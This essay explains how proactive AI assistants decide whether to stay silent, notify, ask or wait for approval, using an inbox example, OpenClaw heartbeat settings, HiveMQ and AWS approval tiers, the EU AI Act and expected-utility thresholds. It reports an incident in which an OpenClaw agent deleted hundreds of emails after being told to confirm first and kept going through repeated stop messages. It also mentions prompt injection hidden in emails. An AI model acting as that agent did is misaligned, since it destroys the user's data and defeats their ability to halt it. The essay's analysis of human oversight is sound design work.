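# When AI assistants that act without a prompt should ask a person

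## What an assistant does when nobody has prompted it

Most people know AI assistants as chatbots. A person types a request, called a prompt, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) writes an answer. An ambient assistant is an AI system that starts work without a prompt, when a timer goes off or an event occurs, and follows standing instructions. The user may be asleep or in a meeting at the time. A standing instruction is one the user gives in advance and expects the assistant to apply every time, such as "archive the newsletters" or "tell me about anything that can't wait until tomorrow".

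In *UX for Agents, Part 2*, Harrison Chase (2024) argued that chat limits people because they have to think of messaging the AI and can usually follow only one task at a time. Chase writes for LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, which are models that can act through other programs as well as write replies. In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025) defined ambient agents by two features. Human messages are not their only trigger, and several agents can run at once. He added that they need not be fully autonomous, and that much depends on when and how they turn to a person. Since nobody is watching, the assistant or the software around it has to decide when to do so.

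An assistant that manages one person's work email might run every 30 minutes, around the clock, and see 200 messages in a day. Two of them need the owner's attention. A conference organiser needs to know by evening whether the owner will speak, and a message that appears to come from a supplier gives new bank details for future invoices. The other 198 are newsletters, receipts, meeting confirmations and long threads the owner was copied into.

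### One background run

A background run is one piece of such work, from the trigger to the assistant's silence, message or action. In the inbox example, the trigger is a set time. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* lists two other kinds for that agent: the arrival of an email that matches a filter, and a development in a topic the user follows, such as a sports team or a share price. Google says a schedule will not run if the user has reached a usage limit or if 15 tasks are already running. Unless the software reports the skipped run, the inbox's owner hears nothing, just as they would after a run that found nothing.

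When the software starts, it gathers the emails that have arrived since the last run (about four, on average), the standing instructions, and perhaps the calendar and some notes from earlier runs. It joins all this into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns text, and the software treats parts of it as commands to archive a message, draft a reply or notify the owner.

The run can then end in five ways. With the supplier's email they look like this:

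- Do nothing. The email stays where it is, and the next invoice goes to the old account.
- Act silently. The assistant changes the bank details in the supplier's record and tells nobody.
- Act and report. It changes the record and sends the owner a note, which helps if the owner reads the note before the next payment. Where the assistant has no power to act, the report is all there is.
- Ask a question. It asks whether the owner was expecting the change.
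- Wait for approval. It prepares the change and leaves the record alone until the owner agrees.

For the last two, the software must be able to stop halfway and resume hours later. Chase describes how LangChain's framework saves the agent's state after each step so that the agent can pause until the person replies.

The model still takes in text and produces text, as it did in a chatbot, but the owner did not write the incoming text and never sees it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a train time can check whether the answer fits their question. After the ten o'clock run, the owner can compare the result only with an instruction from some weeks ago that mentions neither suppliers nor banks. If the assistant reports that nothing needs attention, the owner can check this only by reading the mail, which is the job they wanted to be rid of. Strangers also wrote most of the text, and an email may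 carry hidden instructions that mislead the agent, which is called prompt injection. Google warns users about this in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*.

### Notify, question, review

Chase describes three ways an ambient agent involves a person, and illustrates each with an email assistant. In "notify", the agent tells the user about something without acting on it. For example, it can't sign a Docusign document, but it should tell Chase that one is waiting for his signature. In "question", the agent asks for a fact only the person has, such as whether Chase wants to go to a certain conference. If he has given it no instructions about conferences, he would rather it asked than guessed. In "review", the agent prepares an action, typically an outgoing email, and holds it for the person to check. The person can approve the draft, edit it, or return it with comments.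 Chase suggests that some actions are dangerous enough that a developer may want to hard-code the review, so that it never depends on the model's judgement.

All three patterns produce an attention request, which is any message that asks a person to look, answer or approve. Only questions and reviews are also escalations, which pass a decision to a person instead of leaving it to the assistant. The owner has to glance at a notice but may have nothing to decide.

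Chase writes that human review ensures no errant email goes out, but this works only if the person reads each draft before approving it. His 2024 post also describes a looser arrangement, with the human "on the loop". The agent keeps working, and the person can open a record of its steps, pause the work, go back to the step that went wrong and correct it. This suits a long research job better than an email, which nobody can correct after it is sent. Chase's assistant first sent him its questions in Slack, a workplace chat service, but he found it easy to lose track of them as unanswered notifications piled up. LangChain then built a separate "agent inbox" that lists every open request.

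### The agents on the market in late 2026

Large companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released personal agents of this sort between May and October 2026. The companies' descriptions mix tasks that users assign with tasks that the agents start on their own.

Google's Gemini Spark sits closest to plain delegation. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), the user sets a recurring task, for instance a monthly search of card statements for hidden subscription fees, and Spark asks before it spends money or sends email. The assistant's own initiative has a separate product, Daily Brief, a morning digest that ranks what is urgent in the user's mail and calendar and suggests next steps once the user has opted in. The help page is more cautious than the launch post. If a schedule runs while the user is offline, Google says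 there, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. (*Gemini Spark* (2026), a page of personal notes, has it that Google quietly renamed the product Task in October.)

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant that takes on errands such as booking travel and keeps working after the person closes the app. Muse comes back when something changes or when it needs approval, which it seeks before sending an email or buying anything. It also makes unprompted suggestions based on details it has stored about the person. Users can adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. A second program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. For each action Muse proposes, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

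TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, a journalist's account of his first days with Muse, describes both work he asked for and work Muse did unprompted. At his request, Muse checked whether he had missed anything pressing, found three emails, drafted a reply to one of them, and sent it when he told it to. Without being asked, Muse also told him that his correspondent had answered, alerted him to a password-change email from a travel app, and warned him that an upcoming trip left little time to meet a deadline.

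OpenAI announced its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI began a test for some paying customers in the United States in which the dot also proactively texts its user updates that may be relevant. Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe Duet in a single line, as an app in which Claude "works as a proactive agent". The Romanian news site HotNews.ro reports that users can have Duet check their apps periodically, send a morning summary of the important things, and point out which emails need a reply.

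These are mostly sellers' accounts of what their products can do. Meta, for example, doesn't report how often Muse interrupts people unnecessarily or fails to alert them when it should. Someone would have to count these errors, and an inbox is small enough to do that by hand.

### Counting requests and silences

For this purpose, the five outcomes reduce to two, because the owner either received an attention request or did not. An assistant that acts silently looks the same to the owner as one that does nothing.

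Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant sends ten requests. One is about the conference, and the other nine are about parcel deliveries, a newsletter with "urgent" in its subject line and similar matters. The assistant files the supplier's email in the accounts folder without telling anyone.

| | Assistant sent an attention request | Assistant sent none |
|---|---|---|
| Message needed the owner | Needed request: 1 | Missed escalation: 1 |
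| Message did not need the owner | Needless request: 9 | Correct silence: 189 |

The missed escalation is one kind of silent error, a wrong output, action or omission that nothing alerts a person to when it happens. The owner can see the nine needless requests, though, and can change the instructions if annoyed by them.

Which row a message belongs in is partly a matter of judgement. A request about the bank details would still have been needed even if the supplier turns out to be honest, because the owner could settle the question only by phoning, not from the email. The TechRadar journalist's password notice is harder to place. He had changed the password himself, so he learned nothing new from the notice. But only he could tell his own change from a break-in, and on that view Muse was right to send it. Another user might call it needless, so two people counting the same week of notices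 could get different totals.

The base rate is the share of all events that need a person, here 2 in 200, or 1%. Precision is the share of attention requests that were needed, here 1 of Tuesday's 10, or 10%. Recall is the share of needed requests that the assistant made, here 1 of 2, or 50%.

Accuracy would be a poor substitute for precision and recall. On Tuesday the assistant handled 190 of 200 messages correctly, an accuracy of 95%. An assistant that never contacted the owner would have scored 99%, with a recall of zero. One that forwarded every message would save the owner no reading, yet its recall would be 100% and its precision 1%.

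The low base rate also makes good precision hard to reach. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall, and *f* for the share of messages not needing the owner that set off a request anyway. Then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the assistant catches both important messages every day (*r* = 1) and raises a false alarm on only 5% of the other 198, it makes about ten needless requests a day and two needed ones. Its precision is then about 17%. For half of its requests to be worth the owner's time, the false alarm rate must fall to about 1%, or two of the 198.

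An assistant could estimate the probability that each of its decisions is right. Calibration is the agreement between these estimates and how often the decisions are right. To check it, the owner could review 100 decisions rated 80% likely to be right. If about 80 prove correct, the assistant is well calibrated at that level, and if only 60 do, it is overconfident. If the estimates are reliable, the owner could set an escalation threshold, the probability of being right below which the assistant asks a person.

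An assistant can be well calibrated without being useful. One that stays silent on all 200 messages and rates each silence 99% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated, because 198 of the silences are right. If it asked a person only when its confidence fell below 95%, it would never ask, and it would never mention the supplier's email.

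## Rules written in advance for silence, notice and approval

An escalation threshold depends on the model's estimate of its own reliability. A cruder method that doesn't need this estimate is to have a person write rules, before any email arrives, for when the assistant may stay silent, when it must send a notice and when it must wait for approval. Some of these rules are instructions the model reads along with the email, and others are settings that the surrounding software applies regardless of what the model writes.

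### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and message through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Its developers call the scheduled background run a heartbeat. By default, a heartbeat starts every 30 minutes, as in the inbox example, or every hour with some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models, according to the OpenClaw manual page *Heartbeat*.

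Each time, the software sends the model the same short prompt, with instructions to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md if it exists, follow it strictly, and not revive tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model should reply HEARTBEAT_OK.

HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist of the user's standing instructions. The manual's example opens with "Quick scan: anything urgent in inboxes?", and the model has to work out what counts as urgent. The owner of the example inbox might add "Tell me if anyone asks to change payment details".

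Users can also give each task its own interval, say 30 minutes for the inbox and two hours for the calendar. The software then puts only the tasks that are due into the prompt, and if none is due it skips the run without calling the model. It also skips the run if HEARTBEAT.md exists but contains nothing except headings and blank lines. If the file is missing altogether, though, the run goes ahead and the model decides for itself what to do. A user who deletes the file to quieten the assistant has therefore given it a freer hand. (The way to switch heartbeats off is to set the interval to zero.)

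The software looks for HEARTBEAT_OK at the beginning or end of the model's reply. If it finds the token, it removes it and drops the reply when 300 characters or fewer remain, so a model can add "All quiet this morning" without disturbing anyone. A reply without the token counts as an alert.

In OpenClaw, the model can also call a function instead of writing a reply for the software to interpret. It sets a field named "notify" to false to send the user no message, or to true to send an alert, and writes the alert's text in a second field. If a run produces both a function call and an ordinary reply, the software follows the function call.

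Active hours are simpler. The user sets a start time, an end time and a time zone, and the software skips every run outside them. With the manual's example hours of 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., the inbox assistant would make 26 runs a day instead of 48. An email that arrived at 10:05 p.m. would wait almost eleven hours. The owner may want that delay if nobody pays invoices at night.

### How an alert gets lost

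Suppose the supplier's email arrives shortly before the ten o'clock run. The model reads it and replies: "HEARTBEAT_OK Four new emails, none urgent. The supplier has sent new bank details for future invoices, so you may want to phone them before Friday's payment."

The software finds the token at the start and removes it. The remaining text is 144 characters long, under 300, so the software drops the reply and the owner hears nothing. The model had read the email correctly and written a sensible warning, but it made a formatting mistake by breaking the manual's rule that an alert must not contain HEARTBEAT_OK. The warning may still be in the session's transcript, but the owner would have to look for it there.

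The owner would have received the message if it had been longer than 300 characters. The software treats length as a sign of importance, so it filters out pleasantries but also short warnings. The owner can lower the limit to zero, but then every "All quiet this morning" gets through, up to 48 times a day. The function call is a better remedy because it puts the decision to notify and the text of the alert in separate fields, so the software doesn't have to rely on length. But the model can still set "notify" to false when it should be true.

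An alert in the right form also needs a destination. As of July 2026, the manual gave the default destination as "none", which means that OpenClaw carries out the run but sends nothing to any outside chat app. The quick-start instructions tell users to choose a destination, but an owner who skipped that step would get no message in those apps, whether the run found a fraud warning or four newsletters.

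Until February 2026, OpenClaw sent alerts to the chat the user had used last. Version 2026.2.24 changed the default destination to "none" as part of a fix for a fault that sent heartbeat spam into Discord and other direct messages (OpenClaw, 2026). The change spared people needless requests but also made them miss messages they wanted. According to a comment in OpenClaw's code, the new default left the replies of some scheduled jobs "silently swallowed", and the code beside the comment restores the last chat as the destination for those replies. A later OpenClaw changelog includes the item "Deliver heartbeat alerts to the last conversation by default", so newer versions have probably returned to the old behaviour for all alerts.

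Other settings can also stop alerts. A user can switch off alerts for one account and forget. If the user sets active hours from 08:00 to 08:00 to cover the whole day, the software treats this as a zero-length window and never runs. The checklist can also cause silence. In one case, a heartbeat file caused 13 hours of it, an example of an error that never reaches a person.

The owner can't tell any of these failures from a quiet day. OpenClaw has an option to send HEARTBEAT_OK as a visible message after each uneventful run, so that the user knows the schedule and the connection are working. This option would not have helped with the supplier's email, because the software treated the model's reply as an all-clear and would probably have sent the owner HEARTBEAT_OK.

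### Sorting actions into tiers

Unlike the heartbeat rules, which govern what the owner hears, approval rules govern what the assistant may do before the owner has answered. Developers usually write approval rules by sorting actions into tiers according to the harm each could cause.

HiveMQ, a company whose software moves data between machines in factories, has three tiers, which it calls autonomy lanes. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes them as follows:

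- Autonomous: the agent acts without asking. HiveMQ suggests this for low-risk actions that someone can easily correct, such as logging a reading.
- Supervised: the agent asks and waits, and if nobody answers in time it does whatever the developer chose for that case. This is for reversible actions of middling risk, such as a change of settings.
- Controlled: the agent acts only after a person explicitly agrees. HiveMQ's examples are stopping a production line, deleting records and writing to customers.

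Until someone sets up these lanes, a new HiveMQ agent carries out every action immediately.

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives similar advice to companies that build agents on its servers. The baseline in its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets an agent read data without approval and requires one reviewer for low-risk changes. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders require stricter checks, which may include several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

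Reversibility matters in both schemes, and HiveMQ offers two tests for judging it. The first is whether someone can restore the previous state, and how long that would take. The second is whether anything outside the system will act on the result before anyone can undo it. Archiving a newsletter passes both tests, since the owner can move it back next week. Permanently deleting it fails the first. An email to the conference organiser fails the second, because the organiser may print the programme ten minutes after reading it.

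Payments and outside messages get their own tiers for much the same reason. Undoing them requires cooperation from someone else, who may refuse or have disappeared. HiveMQ adds that developers should judge an action by its widest possible effect, not its typical one. For example, an "archive" action in an inbox may affect one receipt or four years of correspondence.

Neither company has a tier for privacy. Both let an agent read without approval, which is reasonable for a temperature sensor but less so for a mailbox that contains the owner's medical letters and salary. Suppose the assistant finds a hospital appointment and writes "at the clinic until three" in a calendar that the whole office can see. It has not spent money, deleted anything or written to anyone outside the firm. The owner can remove the entry, but colleagues who have seen it will still know. An inbox assistant therefore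 also needs a rule to ask before sharing information with anyone who could not already see it.

### The bank-details email

HiveMQ's first two questions have different answers for a change to a supplier's bank details. The change looks harmless by the first question, because the owner can type the old account number back in within a minute, but not by the second, because correcting the record does not bring the money back once the firm has paid the next invoice.

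AWS's tiers could go wrong here in a similar way. A classifier based only on the kind of operation would treat an edit to a contact record as low-risk. AWS tells developers to consider the resource as well as the operation, which is enough to settle this case. Any change to a field that holds bank details should need the strictest approval, whoever asked for it.

AWS also insists that fixed logic, not a language model reading the same untrusted text, should make the final decision on an action's tier. A fraudster can write "as agreed with your finance team" in an email, and a model may treat the claim as true. A rule that covers every edit to the bank-details field doesn't depend on the email, so nothing in the email can lower the tier.

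The owner then needs information to base a decision on. AWS wants reviewers to see the proposed action, its likely consequences, and the agent's reasoning and sources. For this change, the request should show the old and new account numbers, the sender's address next to the one on file, and the date of the next payment. The owner still has to phone the supplier, using the number in the old record, not the one in the email.

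These approval rules would not have helped on Tuesday, when the assistant only filed the supplier's email. Filing is reversible, free and internal, so any sensible set of tiers would let the assistant do it alone. Approval rules apply only when the assistant proposes something risky, and a missed escalation often involves no risky action. The owner also needs a notice rule, such as having the software send an alert about every supplier email that contains an account number. That rule would have caught Tuesday's email, though it would miss one in which the number appeared only in a scanned letter.

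### When nobody answers

At three in the morning the assistant can ask, but the owner is asleep. AWS counts an approval process with no time limit among the common mistakes, because the agent may then stall indefinitely. Somebody has to decide in advance what the owner's silence will mean. The four usual choices have different effects on the two emails that matter:

| If nobody answers | New bank details | Conference invitation | Dangerous when |
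|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The old account stays in use | The organiser gets no reply and may drop the owner | Waiting does the harm |
| Proceed | The next payment may go to a thief | The owner may have promised a talk they can't give | Nobody can undo the action |
| Ask someone else | A colleague in accounts phones the supplier | A colleague who knows the owner's plans replies | The second person lacks context or shouldn't see the email |
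| Let the draft expire | The proposed change lapses | The draft reply lapses at the deadline | Nobody learns that it lapsed |

Blocking the action is the usual safe choice when nobody answers a request, and it is typically the last resort when AWS lists fallbacks. But blocking is safe only if it is safe to leave things as they are. In HiveMQ's sample configuration, an agent asks permission to stop a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the software rejects the stop and the line keeps running. That may be right for a factory where false alarms are expensive, but someone should choose it knowingly.

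If an agent proceeds when nobody answers, silence counts as consent. HiveMQ's default is to proceed after five minutes. This conflicts with its description of the controlled lane, in which the agent never acts without explicit approval. HiveMQ recommends setting the timeout for that lane to "reject", and a developer would be wise to do so rather than rely on the lane's name.

For night-time runs, HiveMQ suggests continuing after a short timeout, but only for actions that can tolerate an unapproved run. Such a request is in effect a notice with a few minutes in which to object. That's fine for archiving newsletters, but with the bank details, a fraudster could succeed just by sending the email after midnight, when nobody is likely to object in time.

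Passing the request to a second person works in a company with staff on call, and AWS suggests secondary reviewers or a manager. A private individual may have no such person, or none who should be reading their mail. The second person also needs enough background to judge the request, because a colleague who knows only that the supplier "has changed banks" may approve the change because it sounds routine.

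Expiry prevents approvals from taking effect too late. If the owner doesn't approve Tuesday's reply to the organiser until Thursday, the assistant will accept a slot that the organiser has already given to someone else. Setting the draft to expire on Tuesday evening would avoid this. HiveMQ's "skip" option is similar, since the agent moves on without the action for that cycle. HiveMQ also warns that requests from several runs pile up if they stay open for longer than the interval between runs. With a run every 30 minutes, an eight-hour time limit could leave the owner with 16 copies of the same question, unless the software recognises repeats.

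The inbox is probably safest with a mixture of rules. The assistant halts the bank-details change and keeps the old account in place until the owner has phoned. The conference reply needs approval and expires at the organiser's deadline, but the assistant sends a second, more insistent request an hour before. In both cases, the assistant should tell the owner afterwards what happened because they didn't answer. Otherwise an unintended refusal becomes another error that nobody notices.

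### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the software

These rules work only if the assistant stops and waits. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue posted that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) describes her as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", so she knew more than most users about how agents fail.

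Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent instead ran a series of commands to clear out old mail. She asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails before she killed its processes.

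Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software replaces the older part with a shorter version, which may leave out instructions. Yue wrote that the method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

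This explanation fits the way such software works, but it relies on her account, and she was unsure of parts of it. When another user suggested that leftover instructions to "be proactive" might have contributed, she replied, according to Windows Central, that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed one. She called it "the part I haven't figured out yet". CoClaw, a minor website about the software, notes that public material doesn't independently confirm that compaction was the cause or show how she had set up her agent.

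The model may have lost the "confirm before acting" instruction during compaction, or it may have followed an old "be proactive" line instead. Either way, the rule was text in the prompt that the model had to read and follow, and no setting outside the model stopped the deletions.

Afterwards the agent apologised and told Yue that it had written a hard rule into its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a memory file may outlast one in a chat, since the software can load the file for each session. But the model may still overlook or misread it.

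OpenClaw has a rule in its software for commands that the agent runs on the user's computer, which is how Yue's agent got at her mail. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that the computer checks each command against the user's policy and a list of permitted commands, called an allowlist. In "ask" mode, it runs commands on the list at once and asks the user about any others. If it has to ask but can't reach a screen to show the question on, it refuses the command by default. Compaction can't remove this rule, because the software reads it from a settings file every time, not from the conversation.

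Yue's agent used a mail program called gog to search her inbox. A user could put gog on the allowlist for searches only. If the agent then tried to move a message to the trash, the software would find no match and hold the command for approval. But an entry that names only the program permits all of its commands, including deletion. A user can also choose a mode that runs everything without asking, which OpenClaw calls "YOLO". Release notes from the week Yue lost her emails mention exec approvals, so the feature already existed, but her settings are not public.

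OpenClaw's software also ties each approval to what the user saw. If the agent alters a command after requesting approval, the software rejects it as a mismatch. If the command runs a script and the script changes after the approval, the software refuses to run the command. An assistant that asked for approval in the chat and acted on a "yes" would have no such safeguard.

The same distinction applies to stopping an agent. Yue's messages went to a model that was busy with something else. OpenClaw 2026.2.24, which judging by its number came out the day after her post, recognises more messages as commands to abort. The new phrases include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed, though the release notes don't mention her. The notes don't list her other attempt, "Stop don't do anything". A phrase works only if it is the whole message. A person in a panic may still type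 the wrong words, so a button would be better.

A model can forget an instruction, but it can also use judgment in applying it. Software enforces the heartbeat's 300-character rule every time, even when the message it deletes is a fraud warning. It therefore makes sense to reserve software-enforced rules for cases where a wrong refusal does little harm, such as when a deletion has to wait until morning. Rules that suppress messages call for more caution, because the owner sees no sign that a message was wrongly withheld.

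### What fixed tiers leave out

Fixed tiers take no account of circumstances, so they can require approval that isn't needed. If the supplier has already told the owner in person about the new account, asking the owner to approve the change wastes their time. If every outside message needs approval, the owner has to approve "Thanks, got it" as well as a signed contract. Fixed tiers can also be too lenient. HiveMQ points out that a change to one sensor and the same change across a whole site fall into the same risk tier, although the second can do far more damage.

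Too many approvals also make the important ones less reliable. AWS warns that sending everything to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamping, so the reviewer may miss errors. A capable model that had read the owner's calendar and past correspondence could often tell the lunch conversation from a fraud. On this view, fixed tiers prevent the assistant from using the judgement the owner wanted it for.

One argument for fixed tiers is that people can inspect them. The owner can read "any change to bank details needs approval" in a few seconds and know how the assistant will handle those changes next month. If the assistant does something it shouldn't, someone can find and correct the rule that allowed it, then run last month's actions through the new rules to see which would have needed approval. If the assistant relies on a model's judgement instead, the owner can ask why it acted, but the answer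 is more text from the same model, and the next similar email may get different treatment.

In practice, these rules can be hard to inspect because the settings may be in several places. HiveMQ looks for a timeout setting in four places and uses the most specific one. OpenClaw combines the settings for its tools with those of the computer and applies whichever is stricter, so it provides a command that displays the result. A user who has read only one of the settings files may be wrong about what the assistant can do.

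Developers can also write fixed rules that take some context into account. AWS suggests that the logic include how often a request occurs, the time of day, where the request comes from and any recent unusual activity. HiveMQ lets a developer set a confidence threshold below which an action moves to a stricter lane. The threshold makes the rules depend again on the model's estimate of its own confidence, so it is only as good as that estimate.

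AWS also describes standing permissions, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead. For example, the owner could allow the assistant to confirm meetings with six named colleagues. AWS recommends making each permission narrow and easy to revoke, and either excluding riskier operations or having someone reconfirm them regularly. A blanket permission to "send emails" would let the assistant send any email without asking. Even with a narrow permission, the owner decides before anyone knows what the later emails will contain.

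The best compromise is to let context make a rule stricter but never looser. OpenClaw does this in one place: when the agent runs a command, it may request more prompting than the user's settings require, but not less. Similarly, an inbox assistant could be allowed to ask about an ordinary receipt that looks odd, but required to ask about any change of bank details, however convincing. The request will be needless when the owner already knows about the change, but suppliers rarely change banks, and answering takes a minute. The balance is less clear for everyday replies to outsiders, where narrow standing permissions are probably worth the risk.

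### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to put in place.

The system's overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be free to disregard, override or reverse the output, and have a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A chat message that the model might not act on, like those Yue sent, would be hard to defend as such a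 procedure.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand, and it prescribes no tiers or timeouts. But in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions to this rule in policing, migration and border control.

These duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The rest are stand-alone systems for listed purposes, which, according to National Law Review, include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An assistant that sorts one person's newsletters and invoices would not normally qualify, but it could if a company used it to filter job applications arriving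 by email. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks, but never those that profile people.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The AI Omnibus, an EU amending regulation, postponed both dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will now apply to the stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to the products from 2 August 2028.

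## Weighing the cost of acting, asking and staying silent

Rules written in advance treat all emails of one kind alike. An assistant can instead consider each email separately, compare what the owner could gain or lose if it acts, asks or stays silent, and choose the option that is best on average. This requires the probability that the owner wants the action and a value for each possible outcome.

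### LookOut and its two thresholds

This calculation is older than today's language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message in Outlook, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that the developers had initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment without asking.

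Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted),

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form.

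Suppose the inbox assistant could accept a meeting invitation for its owner. Acting is worth 1 if the owner wants to go and −4 if not, because the owner then has to back out and apologise. Asking is worth 0.8 or −0.2. The question costs the owner 0.2 either way, and once it has the answer the assistant does the right thing. Silence is worth 0 in both cases. (Horvitz used a scale from zero to one, but shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the thresholds.) The expected utilities are:

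- Acting: *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4
- Asking: 0.8*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.2
- Silence: 0

Asking beats silence when *p* is above 0.2. Acting beats asking when 5*p* − 4 is greater than *p* − 0.2, or when *p* is above 0.95. The assistant should therefore stay silent when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act when it is above 0.95.

| Probability that the owner wants it | Acting | Asking | Silence | Best choice |
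|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | −0.1 | 0 | Stay silent |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Ask |
| 97% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0 | Act |

An assistant that could not ask would act whenever 5*p* − 4 was above zero, which means whenever *p* was above 80%. Once it can ask, it contacts the owner about invitations it would otherwise have ignored and some it would have accepted on its own.

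The thresholds change with the circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, the threshold for acting is higher when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action is worse then, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is worse.

In the inbox, the conference organiser's deadline has a similar effect. If silence has a utility of −3 when the owner wanted to reply, its expected utility is −3*p*, and the threshold for asking falls from 20% to 5%. The upper threshold stays at 95% because it depends only on the utilities of acting and asking.

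The upper threshold is higher for the supplier's email. If wrongly changing the bank details causes a loss of 400 instead of 4, the assistant should act alone only when it estimates a probability above 99.95% that the change is correct. The owner would need thousands of past changes to check whether such a high estimate is reliable, and a small firm sees only a handful a year. By this calculation, the assistant should ask in practically every case, so almost nothing is lost by having a fixed rule that always requires approval.

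An interruption can also be so disruptive that asking is never the best option. If the owner is on stage and an interruption reduces utility by 0.8, asking has a utility of 0.2 or −0.8, and it doesn't beat both of the other options at any probability. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability, the best option is whichever line is highest, and some lines may never be highest. They also warn that asking, suggesting and acting have no natural order from timid to bold, so an assistant can't assume that it should move through them in that order as its confidence grows.

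LookOut had an easier task than an ambient assistant because its user was at the screen with the message open. The user could correct a wrong guess at once, or click an icon if no help appeared. If the user ignored a question, LookOut showed an apology and withdrew it. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact date of a meeting, it showed the relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. An ambient assistant's user may not discover a wrong action, or a failure to act, for days. Both therefore do more harm than they did with LookOut, so an ambient assistant should ask in more cases.

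### What an answer is worth

The assistant should ask if the expected gain from the answer is greater than the loss from interrupting the owner. If there is a 50% chance that the owner wants to go, the assistant's best choice without asking is to stay silent, which has a utility of 0. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it accepts the invitation only when the owner wants to go, which gives an average utility of 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 for the interruption leaves 0.3, as in the table. At 97%, the answer adds only 0.12, which is less than the 0.2 lost to the interruption, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

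Tang and colleagues conclude that a question has no value as information if no possible answer would change what the assistant believes, what it may do or what it does next. For example, asking "Did you see the supplier's email?" has no such value if the assistant will hold the change whatever the owner replies.

An answer may also help with later emails. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that the same probability can call for different behaviour depending on why the assistant is unsure. Suppose the assistant estimates a 15% chance that the owner wants to attend a local business club's breakfast. The owner may have accepted 15 of the club's last 100 invitations, for reasons the assistant can't see, or this may be the club's first invitation and the assistant is guessing from other people's habits.

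Asking loses 0.05 in both cases if only today's invitation counts. But if the club is new, asking "Do you want to go to these?" may also settle the next ten invitations. There is a 15% chance that the owner says yes to all of them, which would make each worth 1. The answer is therefore worth about 1.5 in future invitations. With the long record, the reply probably settles only today's breakfast.

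An and colleagues propose that an assistant stop trying to predict a choice that stays variable. It would instead take an action that is easily reversed, and ask only when much is at stake. Their paper reports no experiment and sets out a vision, using the example of a home assistant that adjusts lights and blinds. Telling variable choices from predictable ones would still matter in an inbox, where a few well-chosen early questions could replace many later ones.

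### When the assistant's own answer may be wrong

Horvitz's probability concerns what the user wants, whereas *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses the probability that the agent is right. The agent in this paper already has a yes-or-no decision to make, such as whether to approve a loan, so it cannot stay silent. It makes a prediction, estimates its chance of being right, and then either carries out its decision or escalates to a person.

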